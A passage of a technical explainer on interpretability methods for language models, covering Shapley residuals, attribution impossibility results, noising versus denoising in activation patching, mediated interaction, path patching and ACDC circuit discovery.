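Kumar and colleagues keep the Shapley values rather than reporting the interactions, and add *Shapley residuals* to measure how much the values leave out. They place the outputs $v(S)$ at the corners of a hypercube, with one corner for each set of parts and one edge for each way of adding a part to a set. Each edge gives the change in output from adding that part, and the changes for part $i$ are all equal if $i$ doesn't interact with anything.

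Kumar and colleagues build on a decomposition from *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (Stern and Tettenhorst, 2017). For each part $i$, they label each edge that adds $i$ with $i$'s contribution there, and every other edge with 0. They then find the game $v_i$ whose differences along all the edges best fit these numbers by least squares. The value of $v_i$ with all parts present is the Shapley value $\phi_i$. The residual is the remaining mismatch on the edges, which is zero exactly when $i$ contributes the same amount in every context.

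With two parts, the length of each part's residual is half the absolute value of their interaction. It is 0 for the sum, 0.5 for AND and OR, and 1 for XOR. A nonzero length therefore shows that something is missing from the Shapley values, but it can't be used to distinguish backup (OR) from dependence (AND).

Residuals for sets of inputs show which inputs interact. Kumar and colleagues compare $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ with $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$. Each input has a Shapley value of 1 in both functions, although raising $x_2$ has twice the effect in the second. In the second function, $x_2$ and $x_3$ each have a nonzero residual, but the set $\{x_2, x_3\}$ has a residual of zero, so these two inputs interact only with each other.

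They also trained a small decision tree to predict office occupancy from the light level and the hour. At one data point, learning that the light level was 320 raised the predicted probability of occupancy from 0.24 to 0.40 if the hour was unknown, but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.01 if the hour was known to be 10. The Shapley value for light is the average of +0.16 and −0.24, or −0.04. This makes light look almost irrelevant, even though light and hour together nearly rule out occupancy. The large residual is a sign of this mismatch.

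A residual can be nonzero even when the model contains no interaction. Suppose the model is the additive function $x_1 + 3x_2$, the two inputs have correlation $\alpha$, and $v$ is the expected output given the known inputs. Knowing $x_1$ then gives information about $x_2$. At $(1,1)$ the Shapley values are $1 + \alpha$ and $3 - \alpha$, and both residuals have length $2\alpha$.

Computing exact residuals requires the output for every subset of parts, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 parts. The computation might just be feasible for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small are far too many.

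### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that any attribution method that is *complete* and *linear* can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to a change in one input. A method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the average output over a baseline. It is linear, in the sense used here, if each feature in a model that is a sum of single-feature functions gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients is complete and linear, and so is SHAP, a popular method that computes Shapley values for a model's inputs.

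An example with one input shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input be 1, and compare $f(x) = x$ with $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so completeness forces the input's score to be 1 in each case, even though the slope at $x = 1$ is 1 for the first function and −1 for the second. The score is the change in output from the baseline and contains no information about the slope.

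The theorem generalises this to any two behaviours that a user might want to tell apart near the input. It requires a set of possible models rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this. The baseline must also include points outside the neighbourhood in question. One can then bend the function far from the input until the attribution takes any desired value, without changing anything nearby. If a user decides between the two behaviours from the attribution alone, the worst-case probabilities of being right satisfy

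$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1,$$

where specificity is the probability of being right when the model has one behaviour and sensitivity is the probability when it has the other. A coin flip already achieves a total of 1.

A worst case over all possible models might have little to do with trained ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks on eight standard datasets. They used attribution methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Simple gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on the three image datasets.

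The theorem is less damaging than its title suggests, because it concerns particular questions that one can answer without attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues make this point themselves, and recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For example, they show that a test using about 20,000 evaluations can check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels, and that it detects over 90% of real sensitivities with no false alarms. The result assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

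The proof also has little to do with interactions, since the example has only one input. It assumes that features vary over a range, so it doesn't directly cover components that are either present or ablated. Still, the same problem arises in the toy circuits, because a Shapley value of 0.5 doesn't tell us the effect of removing the part. Ablating the part once measures that effect directly, but each ablation tests only one case.

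### Attention and additive models

Additive explanations have a more specific problem with transformers. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer without positional information cannot compute a sum of fixed token weights. The only exceptions are trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

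The proof uses a text that repeats a single word. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, and the softmax function makes the weights sum to 1. If all the tokens are the same, the head averages identical vectors, so its output is the same for one copy of the word as for ten. Everything after the head therefore receives the same input, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. An additive model would add the word's weight again for each copy.

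Real transformers have positional information, which could in principle reveal the length of the text. BERT also places a special token at the start, so the text never consists of one repeated token. The repeated word's share of the attention then grows with each copy, though by less each time. The proof as stated doesn't cover models with either feature, but their later layers would still have to undo the averaging to recover a sum. Leemann and colleagues argue that this is infeasible for networks of reasonable size.

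Their experiments support this. They generated texts from a vocabulary of ten words with known additive weights and trained unmodified transformers, including BERT and GPT-2, to classify them. On texts that repeated "perfect" (weight 1.5), the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant as the text got longer, while fully connected networks followed the correct line fairly well. SHAP gave each copy too high a score in short texts and too low a score in long ones. Repetitive texts were rare in training, which may explain part of the transformers' failure, but they were equally rare for the fully connected networks.

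Leemann and colleagues propose a replacement called SLALOM, which gives each token $t$ two scores, a value $a(t)$ and an importance $s(t)$. The predicted output is

$$F = \sum_i p_i\, a(t_i), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

A token's importance determines its share $p_i$ of the total, and its value determines what it contributes per unit of share. Suppose two words have values of 2 and −1 and shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The output is 1.4. Removing the second word raises it to 2, and removing the first lowers it to −1. Each contribution depends on a denominator that all the tokens determine, as with LayerNorm's shared scale. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

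SLALOM was tested by removing up to ten random tokens from a text and using each explanation to predict the change in the model's output. Its mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the best competing method. The competing methods all assign one score per token and performed about equally, so their error may be close to the lowest that an additive explanation can reach. On a test that only uses the ranking of the tokens, SLALOM was no better than SHAP, with both averaging 0.032 (lower is better). SLALOM's extra score therefore helps predict the size of a change, but may not matter to someone who only wants to know which words are most important.

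Leemann and colleagues claim that additive explanations cannot have high fidelity for transformers, but their proof only rules out an exact match over all texts. An additive model could still be accurate for small changes to one text.

SLALOM also captures only one kind of interaction. Its output is a weighted average of the values of the tokens present, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of those values. If "never" and "forgot" are both negative alone, no choice of importances can make "never forgot" positive, yet this is the interaction that Faith-Shap found in BERT.

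## What does activation patching measure when components interact?

Activation patching measures a component's effect while the rest of the network stays in one state, processing either the clean or the corrupted prompt. These two choices often give different results, and the difference is the component's interaction with the rest of the network. A Shapley value instead averages the component's effect over many states.

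### Patching in two directions

Patching replaces a component's output in one run of the model with its output from another run. On the IOI task, one could proceed as follows:

1. Take the clean prompt about Mary and John, and a corrupted prompt with three different names.
2. Run the model on both prompts. Save the output of every component, along with the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
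3. Run the model on one of the prompts again, but overwrite one component's output with the value saved from the other prompt. Later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream.
4. Record the change in the logit difference. Repeat for every component and average over many prompt pairs.

In *noising*, the third step runs the clean prompt with the component set to its corrupted value. A large drop in the logit difference means the behaviour needs this component. In *denoising*, the third step runs the corrupted prompt with the component set to its clean value. A large rise means this component is enough to restore the behaviour. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*.

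The table shows patching in both directions for one part of each toy circuit. The clean prompt turns both parts on, and the corrupted prompt turns both off.

| Circuit | Clean run | Clean run, part corrupted | Corrupted run, part clean | Corrupted run | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of halves | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
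| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Noising detects components that combine as an AND but misses those that combine as an OR, while denoising does the reverse. For XOR, the same component appears to help under one method and hurt under the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate another difference between noising and denoising with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds both the head and the neuron. Denoising the head has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron restores the answer, because its saved value already reflects the earlier computation. A successful denoising experiment can therefore leave the earlier parts of a circuit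 undetected.

### The interaction term

Write $Y(a)$ for the output on the clean prompt $a$, $Y(a')$ for the output on the corrupted prompt $a'$, and $M(a)$ and $M(a')$ for the component's own output on each. The noised run gives $Y(a, M(a'))$ and the denoised run gives $Y(a', M(a))$. The noising effect (NIE) and the denoising effect (PIE) are

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

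Subtracting one from the other gives the *mediated interaction*:

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

This is the pairwise interaction formula, with the component as one part and the rest of the network as the other. The toy circuits therefore have the same values as before, such as 1 for AND and −1 for OR. INT can be large in trained models. The IOI head with the largest denoising effect is a name mover. Its denoising effect is 2.575 but its noising effect is only 0.294, so INT is −2.281.

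Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the result as NIE = PIE + INT. They interpret PIE (*pure indirect effect*) as the effect of the component alone, and INT as what noising adds to it. This interpretation depends on treating the corrupted prompt as the baseline. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, either prompt can serve as the clean one, and exchanging them turns the noising effect into the denoising effect. Noising and denoising seem better described as measuring the component against different backgrounds.

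The terms come from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a treatment's effect that passes through some intermediate variable from the part that does not. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. Treating this patient without aspirin achieves nothing. If aspirin alone also achieves nothing, then both the direct and the indirect effect are zero, although the treatment cures the patient. The full decomposition needs a third term:

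$$Y(a) - Y(a') = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT},$$

where the pure direct effect, $\text{PDE} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$, is what the treatment does when the aspirin stays at its untreated level. For this patient, INT is the whole effect.

The abbreviation NIE can mislead readers of the older papers. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the effect of giving the untreated patient the aspirin, so it corresponds to PIE here. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which brought mediation analysis to language models, follows Pearl's usage, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same name for the noising effect.

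### The route around every component

INT would be zero if everything that distinguishes the two prompts had to pass through the patched component, but the residual stream lets information bypass it. Patching one head replaces only that head's term in the residual stream's sum. The terms from earlier layers and from other heads in the same layer keep their values from the run's own prompt, so later layers receive a mixture of clean and corrupted signals. Information can bypass an MLP in a similar way, because the MLP's output is added to the same stream it reads from.

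A bypass alone does not produce an interaction. The later layers must also combine the two signals nonlinearly. Let $\Psi(z)$ be the final output as a function of the stream $z$ just after the component has written to it, $\delta_M$ the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in its bypass. If the stream is $z'$ on the corrupted prompt, the four runs place it at $z'$, $z' + \delta_M$, $z' + \delta_B$ and $z' + \delta_M + \delta_B$, the corners of a parallelogram $P$. INT is the amount by which the effect of the step $\delta_M$ changes once the step $\delta_B$ has happened. Vaidyanathan and colleagues integrate along both sides of the parallelogram to get

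$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \kappa\,\|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|.$$

The matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$ measures how curved the downstream computation is. Here $\bar H$ is the average of this matrix over $P$, and $\kappa$ is the largest norm it has anywhere in $P$. INT is zero if either change is zero, or if $\Psi$ has no curvature between the four runs.

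The distance between the prompts strongly affects how additive a component looks. Suppose the output is the product of two numbers, one from the component and one from its bypass. Both are 1 on the clean prompt and $1 - d$ on the corrupted prompt. The noising effect is $d$, the denoising effect is $d(1-d)$, and INT is $d^2$. With $d = 1$ the effects are 1 and 0, the same as for the AND circuit. With $d = 0.1$ they are 0.1 and 0.09, which most people would read as a nearly additive component, even though the output is still the same product.

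Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the relationship on six IOI heads in GPT-2 small by moving the patched value gradually from clean to corrupted. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The formula predicts this if the bypass change stays fixed and the average curvature stays about the same.

### How far the two rankings agree

Researchers mostly use patching scores to rank components, so a practical test is whether noising and denoising rank attention heads in the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this agreement with Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the Greater-Than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 41. The corrupted prompt changes the starting year to 1701.

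| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word switched between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

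The paper attributes the pattern to how similar the two prompts are. The best evidence is the pair of IOI results in GPT-2 small, where only the corruption differs. The comparison between tasks is less clear, because the Greater-Than corruption changes just two digits, yet the agreement is about as low as for IOI with three new names. The formula depends on how far the activations move, and the number of changed words is a poor measure of that.

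The correlation also counts every head equally. Most heads have almost no effect on any one task, so even a tiny INT can reorder them. This may partly explain the very low correlations in larger models, since GPT-2 medium has 384 heads and GPT-2 XL has 1,200. It can't be the full explanation, because the top-ranked heads move too. On IOI, the head that ranks first under denoising ranks twelfth under noising.

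High agreement between the two rankings doesn't mean the experiment is better either. With swapped names, they agree partly because both miss the same heads. Both prompts contain a repeated name, which is what induction heads detect, so noising would leave all four of these heads out of the top 26. When the names are new, noising ranks one of them second.

### Interactions that come from the output measure

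INT also depends on what $Y$ stands for. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference, so they don't interact in logits. If the difference starts at 0, the probability of the right name (considering only the two names) goes from 0.50 with neither head to 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. INT in probabilities is then −0.28, and the heads look redundant. If the difference starts at −4, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, INT is +0.28, and the same heads appear to depend on each other. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probabilities because a component's effect on a probability depends heavily on the starting point.

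Vig and colleagues reported one of the earliest results on interactions in language models. They gave GPT-2 models prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised this ratio from 0.14 to 13.1. They then kept the original prompt and patched in neuron values from the altered one. In GPT-2 small, patching all the neurons together raised the ratio by an average of 112.3 times its original value, but the effects of patching them one at a time summed to only 4.0 times that value. Vig and colleagues concluded that the neurons act synergistically.

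Much of this gap may come from using a ratio. If the neurons' effects added in the logits, they would multiply in the ratio. If many small effects together multiplied the ratio by 113.3, the effects measured separately would sum to about $\ln 113.3 \approx 4.7$, close to the reported 4.0. This calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over prompts, but it suggests that neurons with no interaction in the logits could produce a gap of about this size.

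Vig and colleagues found much less interaction between attention heads. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared two possible endings. The summed effects of single heads differed from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. The total effect was also close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which requires INT to be small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the small distance between prompts that differ in one pronoun.

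### Benchmarks with almost no interaction

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on models whose circuits they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that produces such models by turning a readable program into the weights of a transformer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in 129 compiled programs from the repository of InterpBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In 99 of them, INT was below $10^{-5}$ for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

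The compiler causes this by storing each program variable in its own set of directions in the residual stream. Each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component can then produce an interaction only if a later operation combines that component's output with something else the corruption changed, for instance by comparing two counts.

A method that relies on noising alone could therefore get a perfect score on most of these programs, since denoising would give the same numbers. That score would be weak evidence of how well the method handles backup components in a trained language model.

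The result does not apply directly to the models in *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), which are new transformers trained to imitate compiled ones. Gupta and colleagues consider compiled transformers too unrealistic for tuning circuit-finding methods, partly because most of their weights and activations are zero. During training, they swap activations between two inputs in both the compiled and the new model, and penalise any difference between the two models' outputs. They also penalise any effect that components outside the intended circuit have on the new model's output.

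The training itself probably causes much of the lack of interaction in these models. INT is calculated from two ordinary runs and two runs with swapped activations, and the training makes the outputs of such runs match. In the 16 main models, the match reached 100% on held-out inputs. For tasks where the output is a category, however, only the predicted category has to match, so interactions could remain in the logits.

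### Patching several components at once

Patching one component at a time measures how each interacts with the rest of the network. Patching a group adds the interactions among its members. Let $Y_C$ be the output on the clean prompt when every component in the set $C$ has its corrupted value, so that $Y_\emptyset = Y(a)$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$Y_\emptyset - Y_C = \sum_{M \in C} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \ge 2}} \text{xINT}(T),$$

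where xINT is the cross-interaction, extended from pairs to larger sets. Replacing each NIE with PIE + INT splits the joint effect into denoising effects, interactions with the rest of the network, and interactions within the group. Like the Möbius sum, the theorem is an exact identity and says nothing about how large the terms are.

In the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, with average activations as replacements, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the MLP in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other. The MLP in layer 0 had a negative cross-interaction with each of the next three, between −0.286 and −0.391, as one would expect if later MLPs use its output. Adding the MLPs' individual scores would therefore underestimate the damage from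 ablating some groups of MLPs and overestimate it for others.

The same problem affects faithfulness tests. The test for IOI ablates 118 heads at once, and the single-head scores that researchers used to choose the circuit do not determine the result.

### Using the interaction as a diagnostic

One could remove INT by ranking components on their denoising effects alone. On the IOI task with new names, however, this drops eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name, or help detect it, out of the top 26. Their clean output is of little use to a network that is otherwise processing a prompt with no repetition. Ranking by denoising alone therefore recovers the heads that were missing before but misses these instead.

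Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report INT instead. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), whose *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* makes the same case for epidemiology, where many researchers regard the term as a nuisance. Acid reflux, for example, inflames the oesophagus. The inflammation can lead to cancer while the reflux continues, but it heals if the reflux stops. This is mediated interaction, because the intermediate damage is harmful only in the presence of its cause. Radiation damage to the gonads, by contrast, causes infertility even after the exposure has ended, which is a pure indirect effect. A doctor would want to know the difference because removing the cause still helps in the first case.

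In a neural network, a large INT is a sign that a component's score depends on the prompts and on the state of the other components. INT also takes relatively few runs to measure. In GPT-2 small, noising the 144 heads one at a time takes 144 patched runs per prompt pair, and denoising them takes another 144, whereas ablating every pair of heads would take 10,296.

But INT does not identify which other components are involved, and its sign is not enough to determine how they interact. For example, five of the IOI circuit's backup heads, which can take over from the name movers, have a negative INT, but three of the five have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are present.

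A small INT does not prove independence either. Suppose either of two routes can produce the answer, and each route needs two heads working in parallel. Noising one head leaves the other route intact, and denoising one head leaves its partner corrupted. The noising effect, denoising effect and INT are therefore all zero for each of the four heads, even though the heads together produce the answer.

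### Preemption and overdetermination

Philosophers have struggled with the same problem in defining causation. In David Lewis's 1973 theory, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Noising applies this test to a component. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses two standard difficulties for such theories. In the first, *overdetermination*, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so its breaking depends on neither throw. In the second, *preemption*, Suzy's rock gets there first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had not. The breaking again does not depend on Suzy's throw, although her rock broke the bottle. Doubts about preemption later led Lewis to revise the theory substantially, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's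 *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

Overdetermination corresponds to an OR circuit, in which either component is enough to produce the output. Denoising therefore finds both components, while noising them one at a time misses both. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown a clear case in a large language model, and that similar components usually add to each other's effects enough for each to be visible. The two MLPs in the Greater-Than task are at most a partial case, since each has a clear effect alone.

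Mueller argues that this all-or-nothing puzzle matters for networks even though their effects come in degrees, because researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold, so each component is either kept or dropped. A component that shares a function with others can easily fall below the threshold. Missing a few such components may matter even in a large search, because a network may store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, and the omissions would then be concentrated in those behaviours.

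Mueller treats the backup heads in the IOI circuit as a case of preemption, and suggests that an ordinary ablation would find the main component but not its backup. The ablation would find the main component only if the backup compensates incompletely, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as the usual case. If the backup compensated fully, noising would miss the main component too.

Mueller's remedy is to test in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda also advise. This works for overdetermination, but both tests can miss a fully preempted backup. Such a backup is inactive on the clean prompt because the main component already performs the task, and on the corrupted prompt because the task is absent. Its saved values are therefore the same for both prompts, so swapping them changes nothing. The IOI backup heads are easier to find because they are partly active on clean prompts, and denoising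 ranks the four most similar to name movers between 4th and 12th. Finding a completely inactive backup requires removing the main component first, or following Mueller's broader suggestion of injecting high activations into inactive components.

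## Does patching single paths or connections avoid the problem?

Patching a single connection does not remove interactions, because two connections can still interact at the component where they meet. It can show whether one component influences another directly. Activation patching passes a component's changed output to every later component, while *path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced for the IOI circuit, passes it to one chosen receiver.

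### One sender and one receiver

The receiver can be the final residual stream or one of an attention head's three inputs. A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies. The procedure for a given sender and receiver is:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts, and store every head's output on both.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender set to its corrupted output and every other head frozen at its clean output. Recompute the MLPs and normalisations, and store the input that reaches the receiver.
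3. Run the clean prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the stored value. Recompute everything after the receiver as usual, and record the change in the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head. Routes through MLPs stay open, so "direct" here means only that no other head is involved.

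Wang and colleagues used this to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the output. With the final stream as the receiver, patching three heads in layers 9 and 10, the name movers, caused large drops in the logit difference. Patching two other heads raised it, because those heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. With the name movers' queries as the receiver, the same procedure identified four S-inhibition heads.

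Ordinary patching could not have established these connections. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two cases in which component A affects the output. In one, A acts only through B. In the other, A acts directly, while B reads A's signal and amplifies or partly cancels it. Patching A gives the same kind of result in both cases, but only the second has a direct path from A to the output. The freezing step is needed to tell them apart. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) omits this step and notes that its scores therefore include effects that pass through intermediate components and do not establish that two heads communicate directly.

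Path patching in this form is still a noising experiment, because everything except the one connection starts from its clean value. A connection with a working backup can therefore look unimportant. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by knocking out the main ones and then repeating path patching.

### Two paths that meet at a threshold

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Their running example is a residual network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$:

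$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each appearance its own variable separates the paths:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

One can now feed the clean input to some paths and the corrupted input to others. Suppose the clean input is 1, the corrupted input is 0, and $f_0(x) = x$. Let $f_1$ be a threshold function of its total input $z$. If $f_1(z) = \max(0, z-1)$, the second layer outputs 1 only when both of its incoming paths carry the clean input, like an AND. If $f_1(z) = \min(1, z)$, one clean path is enough, like an OR. The table shows how much the output changes when one corrupts a single path in the clean run (noising) or restores a single path in the corrupted run (denoising).

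| Path | AND, noising | AND, denoising | OR, noising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input straight to output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Through $f_0$ only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Through $f_1$ only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Through $f_0$, then $f_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the four effects | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Actual effect of all four | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The path effects sum to 4 or 2, although the total effect is 3 in every case. Working with paths does help locate the problem, because the two paths that bypass $f_1$ add exactly. The whole discrepancy therefore comes from the two that meet at the threshold.

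Two signals can feed into the same component without interacting strongly. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals about which name to avoid, one based on its identity and the other on its position. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from prompts where one or both signals pointed to the wrong name. The logit difference was 3.55 with both signals correct, 1.77 with the identity reversed, −0.99 with the position reversed and −3.16 with both reversed. The interaction is $3.55 - 1.77 + 0.99 - 3.16 = -0.39$, which is small compared with the total change of 6.71.

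The larger difficulty is that the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any of the 12 heads in each attention layer or skip the layer, and can then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, paths, even without distinguishing token positions or a head's three inputs. Scoring every path is possible only for much smaller graphs, such as the one with 16,384 paths in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026).

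### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test a set of paths together instead of scoring each one separately, so their method doesn't assume that path effects add. A researcher proposes a set of important paths, then feeds the same corrupted input to all the other paths at once. The *average unexplained effect* is the average size of the resulting change in the output. The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of this effect to the effect of corrupting every path under study.

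They applied it to induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. Induction is continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting "athan" after "N" when "Nathan" occurred earlier. In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it. An induction head in the second layer then finds the token whose mark matches the current token, and copies it.

Under this account, only certain paths should matter for each of the induction heads' inputs. Restricting only the values to those paths explained 64.1% of the effect, restricting only the queries explained 48.7%, and restricting only the keys explained 53.3%. Restricting all three together explained 28.2%. The unexplained shares from the separate tests sum to 134%, but the joint test left only 72% unexplained, so the separate shares can't be added to get the joint one. Some of this gap comes from taking absolute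 values, which makes opposite errors add in the separate tests but cancel in the joint one.

Adding missing paths for longer repeated sequences, and for one head's tendency to repeat earlier tokens regardless of context, raised the proportion explained to 73.5%.

A high proportion explained shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but not that they are complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters. With five voters, any three that receive the clean input will determine the result, so a hypothesis that names only those three leaves no effect unexplained, even though the other two have the same role. More realistically, a subset of several correlated signals may be enough to saturate the function they feed.

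Paths can also drop out of an explanation because they cancel. If $f_0(x) \approx -x$ on the data, the direct path and the path through $f_0$ each have a large effect, but corrupting both changes almost nothing. Calling the pair unimportant is reasonable for that data, but may be wrong on inputs where they don't cancel.

### Greedy search over connections

There are far fewer connections than paths. Each component can connect to every later one, so the number of connections grows with the square of the number of components, as *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided GPT-2 small into a graph with about 32,000 connections and automated the search for a circuit. Their algorithm, ACDC, works as follows:

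1. Start with the full graph and a threshold $\tau$.
2. Go through the components from the output back to the input. For each one, try corrupting its incoming connections in turn.
3. Measure how much further the output distribution moves from the original model's, using the KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions).
4. If the increase is below $\tau$, leave the connection corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.

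On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These connections covered all five component types in the known circuit. ACDC was worse at finding components that push the model away from the right answer. On IOI, it missed the negative name movers when it measured logit difference, and it recovered them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

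ACDC tests each connection in a graph that is already partly pruned, so the result can depend on the order of the tests. For an OR with inputs A and B, if ACDC tests A first, it removes A because the output does not change. It then keeps B, because removing B as well would destroy the output. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Conmy and colleagues confirmed in a toy transformer that ACDC finds only one input of an OR. For an AND, ACDC keeps both inputs because removing either one destroys the output.

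The order of testing also mattered in a trained model. ACDC normally tests higher-numbered heads in a layer before lower-numbered ones. On the induction task, in a two-layer model with 305 connections, Conmy and colleagues got better results by reversing the order. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so ACDC's results depend partly on something other than the model's properties.

Small losses can also add up, because the threshold applies to each removal separately. With $\tau = 0.001$, a thousand removals that each cause a loss slightly below the threshold could together cause a loss of almost 1.

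Later methods are meant to make the search less arbitrary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a greedy search that repeats its passes until it can remove nothing more. *LAWFUL* (2026) prunes in eight random orders and keeps the smallest circuit it finds, though a smaller one may exist. Trying several orders helps when, for example, a single connection and a chain of three connections can each produce the output. A search that tests the single connection first will remove it and keep the longer chain. But keeping only the smallest circuit still leaves out the chain, even though it can also produce the output.

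Removing the whole circuit and searching again can reveal a backup that the first search discarded. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models and found that the circuits from the second search had almost no faithfulness. This is decent evidence against a compact backup for the behaviour studied, though the paper notes that the search could have missed redundancy spread over many connections.

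### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen and colleagues use these failures to classify connections. They call a component's incoming connections an AND gate if it needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if their effects add. The table shows what a greedy search such as ACDC recovers in each direction, and the fewest connections a circuit needs. Completeness here has the narrower meaning that removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour.

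| Gate | Noising finds | Denoising finds | Needed for faithfulness | Needed for completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | all | one | all | any one |
| OR | one | all | any one | all |
| ADDER | all | all | all | all |

The noising and denoising columns follow from the patching effects derived in the previous section. A greedy search that uses noising therefore tends to produce a circuit that is faithful but includes only one input of each OR gate.

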